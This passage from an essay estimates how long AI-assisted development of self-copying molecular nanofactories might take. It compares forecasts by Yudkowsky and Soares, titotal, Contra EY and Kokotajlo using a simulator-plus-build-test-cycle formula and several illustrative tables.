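This line of research has progressed since 2023, when titotal called it "fairly dead". CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since developed a new way of using a scanning tunnelling microscope, which detects atoms by the tiny electric current that flows between them and a probe. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the work, to which Freitas and Merkle contributed.

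In May 2026 the company reported using the method to move pairs of carbon atoms from specially made molecules to chosen sites on silicon (Kirby, 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reported adding carbon atoms and removing silicon atoms at chosen positions.

These results are progress on the first of the Collaboration's four stages, although on silicon instead of diamond. Making a gear is still a long way off. Kirby explains that building upwards from a surface requires tools that can place fragments reliably and then keep working on the resulting structure.

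### The case for a short timetable

Yudkowsky and Soares start from biology in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another online supplement to their book. Algae are microscopic, solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. Inside them, ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions. Proteins can also help make other materials, such as bone in animals. So self-copying molecular factories are possible, because they already exist in nature.

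They then argue that engineers could do better than evolution, which can build a complicated machine only if each small step towards it is useful. Suppose five genetic changes help only in combination, and each is present in 10% of a population. Only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so the combination will almost never spread. An engineer can make all five changes at once. Engineers could also use materials stronger than proteins, which hold their shape mainly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond.

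Yudkowsky and Soares believe that designing molecular machines is mostly a thinking problem, which would suit an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people. They don't expect the testing to take very long. They call this their best guess and don't say how many tests would be needed.

Biology is strong evidence that some kind of molecular factory can exist. It is weaker evidence for factories that build with diamond, since no organism does. It is also little help in estimating development time, because evolution took billions of years and an engineer would work completely differently.

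Another example shows how long a technology can take to develop after someone calculates that it is possible. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the world's books would fit in a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide, if each bit of information took 100 atoms. He was right about the direction of computing, but 67 years later memory cards still store information much less densely than that.

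### The case for decades

titotal, who simulates materials for a living, doubts that better theory could make experiments unnecessary. Even approximate quantum calculations can occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks. He also points to earlier forecasts that failed. In 1995 Drexler's rough figure for the arrival of molecular nanotechnology was 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest. titotal's own guess is at least 60 years at the 2023 rate of research, if it happens at all. He made it before CBN's results, and it isn't a forecast of what advanced AI could do.

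The head of another molecular nanotechnology company took a similar view in an online discussion, and expected years of laboratory work whether a person or a machine was in charge. Their team found that reactions often didn't go as simulations had predicted, so it now uses the laboratory instead of simulation, trying a reaction, looking at the result and changing whatever didn't work. They thought a simulator that was right 90% of the time would speed this up tremendously, but would be nowhere near good enough for a one-shot design. This is useful testimony from someone who wants the technology to succeed, but outsiders can't check the results behind it.

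*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* compares nanomachines with electronics. An experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, because other people have already measured every component on it. Nobody has a catalogue of measured parts for nanomachines. The essay concludes that developing them would require high-quality laboratories and could take years.

The longest estimate that allows for AI comes from *Contra EY*, a June 2022 essay replying to Yudkowsky. It estimates that developing a new kind of engineering would take at least 30 years, however clever the designer, because AI would at first depend on people for physical work. The table shows the inventions that estimate is based on.

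| Invention | Period counted | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | The Wright brothers' first work to mass production | 27 |
| Submarine | First proof of concept to one that could sink a warship | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's theory of relativity to Hiroshima | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | First synthesis to mass production | 36 |
| LED lighting | Experimental device to commercial lighting | at least 30 |
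| Digital photography | Development to overtaking film | about 30 |

The median is 33 years, but it depends heavily on when counting starts and stops. The Wright brothers took only four years to build a working prototype. The atomic bomb took less than seven years from the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. One commenter on *Contra EY* objected that hardly anyone was working on submarines for much of those 63 years, and suggested counting from when people began a deliberate effort. The list is therefore poor evidence for a 30-year minimum, although it shows that a first demonstration and a useful product can be decades apart.

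### How strong the replies are

Several people have correctly replied that the computing demands of today's methods don't limit methods that nobody has invented yet. The sceptics also sometimes overstate their case. Chemists had already run a coupled-cluster calculation on a whole small protein when the practitioner claimed that the most accurate practical methods could handle nothing larger than helium.

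The practitioner's better argument was that AlphaFold could learn from a huge archive of measured protein structures, but no such archive exists for the reactions that would build diamond-like machines. AI could still train a model on approximate calculations, but it would need experiments to find out where the model was wrong.

A reply, apparently by Yudkowsky, to the essay on nanobots draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with proteins. He writes that in 2008 people told him even a superintelligence probably couldn't predict how proteins fold, though he had claimed only that it could handle special cases chosen for being easy to predict. A far weaker AI later learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins. This is a fair objection to treating the amount of computation one method needs as a barrier, but it doesn't solve the problem of the missing data.

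The best reply may be that designers can choose easy cases, because they don't need to predict every reaction. For example, a tool might be able to cause either a wanted reaction or an unwanted one, with a simulated energy barrier 20 kcal/mol higher for the unwanted one. If the simulator has overestimated that difference by 8 kcal/mol, the real difference is 12, and at room temperature the tool would still cause the wanted reaction more than 600 million times as often. If the predicted difference were only 5 kcal/mol, the same error would make the unwanted reaction more common. Designers who use only reactions with large differences can therefore use a mediocre simulator.

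The practitioner's company already chooses reactions that strongly favour the intended product, but it still checks each result in the laboratory. A designer also has to find a safe reaction for everything the tools must do, including releasing the carbon. The designer can compare only the unwanted reactions that somebody has thought of.

Once the first tools work, the rest of the design may become easier. A commenter on the essay pointed out that engineers simulate a transistor in detail once, then treat it as a simple component when they design a circuit. The practitioner agreed that simulations that need little computing power were good enough for parts that were large, rigid and slow-moving. If so, most of the experiments would be for the first few tools.

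Evidence against one route is also weak evidence about what a more capable designer would do, because the designer could choose another route. titotal himself thinks that if nanofactories are possible, they probably won't use diamond. If five routes each had an independent 15% chance of working within some period, the chance that at least one would work would be 56%. But the routes share some obstacles, such as the need for a good laboratory, so the true figure would be lower. And if the route people chose as their best example turns out not to work, that should lower their confidence in the others a little.

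### A fast case and a slow case

Epoch's procedure begins by choosing a concrete target, and here the choice strongly affects how likely the target is to be physically possible. In the comments on titotal's article, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that a self-copying diamond-based factory is physically possible at about 80%, while titotal put it at 10% at most. Both thought it very likely that something more impressive than existing life was possible if the factory could use any material. The estimate below is for a general-purpose, self-copying factory made of any material, and assumes that such a factory is possible.

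The formula is the one from the start:

total time = simulator time + number of build-test cycles × length of a cycle

The inputs here are illustrative, and nobody in the dispute has proposed them. Ten cycles for each of the Collaboration's four stages makes 40 cycles, which take 2.3 years at three weeks each or 10 years at three months each.

Three weeks would require a highly automated laboratory, while three months is close to the time chip factories take today. A commenter quoted in *Contra EY* says a complicated chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw materials to finished product, even with all the machinery in place.

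In the fast case, building the simulator takes six months, assuming, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that the work is mostly thinking. In the slow case, it takes eight years, about as long as researchers needed to develop the first weapons codes and to simulate the division of a very simple cell.

| Case (illustrative) | Simulator time | Cycles | Length of a cycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 months | 40 | 3 weeks | 2.8 years |
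| Slow | 8 years | 40 | 3 months | 18 years |

The formula assumes that laboratory work starts only when the simulator is ready, but a sensible team would start laboratory work and simulator development at the same time. If the laboratory needed all 40 cycles anyway, the slow case would take 10 years and the simulator would have contributed nothing.

The fast case also leaves out the time to build the laboratory. Kokotajlo thought a million superintelligences with a cooperative country's help could build a specialised automated laboratory in a couple of years at most, and perhaps in less than one. titotal expected it to take more than a few years. Adding one year brings the fast case to 3.8 years, nearly twice Cotra's upper figure.

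The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate how many cycles would fit within each forecast. The results in the next table use the same simulator times and leave out laboratory time.

| Forecast | Simulator time | Length of a cycle | Cycles that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Cotra's upper figure) | 6 months | 3 weeks | 26 |
| 2 years (Cotra's upper figure) | 6 months | 3 months | 6 |
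| 30 years (*Contra EY*) | 8 years | 3 months | 88 |
| 60 years (titotal, at the 2023 rate of research) | 8 years | 3 months | 208 |

Cotra's forecast therefore requires very short cycles, very few of them, or both. Anyone who expects 30 years has to explain why AI would need 88 three-month cycles, or why each cycle would take much longer than three months.

### Which input matters most

A middle case with two years for the simulator and 40 cycles of six weeks each takes 6.6 years in total. Changing one input at a time from this case shows how much each affects the total.

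| Input changed | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator time | 6 months | 5.1 years | 8 years | 12.6 years |
| Length of a cycle | 3 weeks | 4.3 years | 3 months | 12 years |
| Number of cycles | 4 | 2.5 years | 400 | 48 years |

The number of cycles affects the total most, partly because its range is so wide, a factor of ten in each direction. Nobody has good grounds for a narrower range. Even a factor of four each way, from 10 cycles to 160, would give totals from about 3 to 20 years, a wider spread than either of the other inputs produces.

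The inputs also affect one another. A better simulator takes longer to build but should reduce the number of cycles, and the time this saves depends on how long each cycle lasts. A simulator that takes eight years to build has to replace more than 32 cycles to save any time if each cycle lasts three months, and about 140 if each lasts three weeks. So the faster laboratories become, the less reason there is to wait for a simulator. If AI can run experiments as quickly as Amodei hopes, the practitioner's method of trying reactions and fixing what fails might be faster than simulation.

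titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed about which input would hold AI back. titotal thought it would be experiments, because AI would either have to work at the pace of human laboratory staff or spend years building an automated laboratory. Kokotajlo was torn between experimental data and computing power. He thought people would just carry out the AI's instructions and wouldn't slow it down much. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance of success within a few years, and admitted that he had more or less made the number up. Given how much the total depends on the number of cycles, it is hard to see how anyone could do much better at the moment.

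### Evidence and guesses

The length of a cycle has the most evidence behind it. Chip factories provide a figure for complicated products, and the Liverpool robot shows that some chemistry can go much faster. Neither closely resembles moving single atoms under a microscope. The Nottingham group's work on diamond is a closer match, but the group didn't complete a useful cycle in ten months.

The simulator times come from other fields. Eight years is reasonable for people writing a large new simulator, and by the speed-up formula, AI and extra laboratories could cut that to little more than a year. Six months is a guess that would be plausible if existing data were nearly sufficient, but the lack of an archive of reactions suggests that they aren't.

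The number of cycles is almost entirely a guess, because nobody has finished even the first of the four stages on diamond. Companies such as CBN could soon provide the best evidence by publishing how many rounds of testing each new operation took, including the failures. Forecasters could then see whether the number was falling as the researchers gained experience. If a team needed fifty rounds to place its first carbon atoms reliably but only five for the next kind of atom, that would support the fast case. If each new operation took as many rounds as the last, even the slow case would probably underestimate the time needed.
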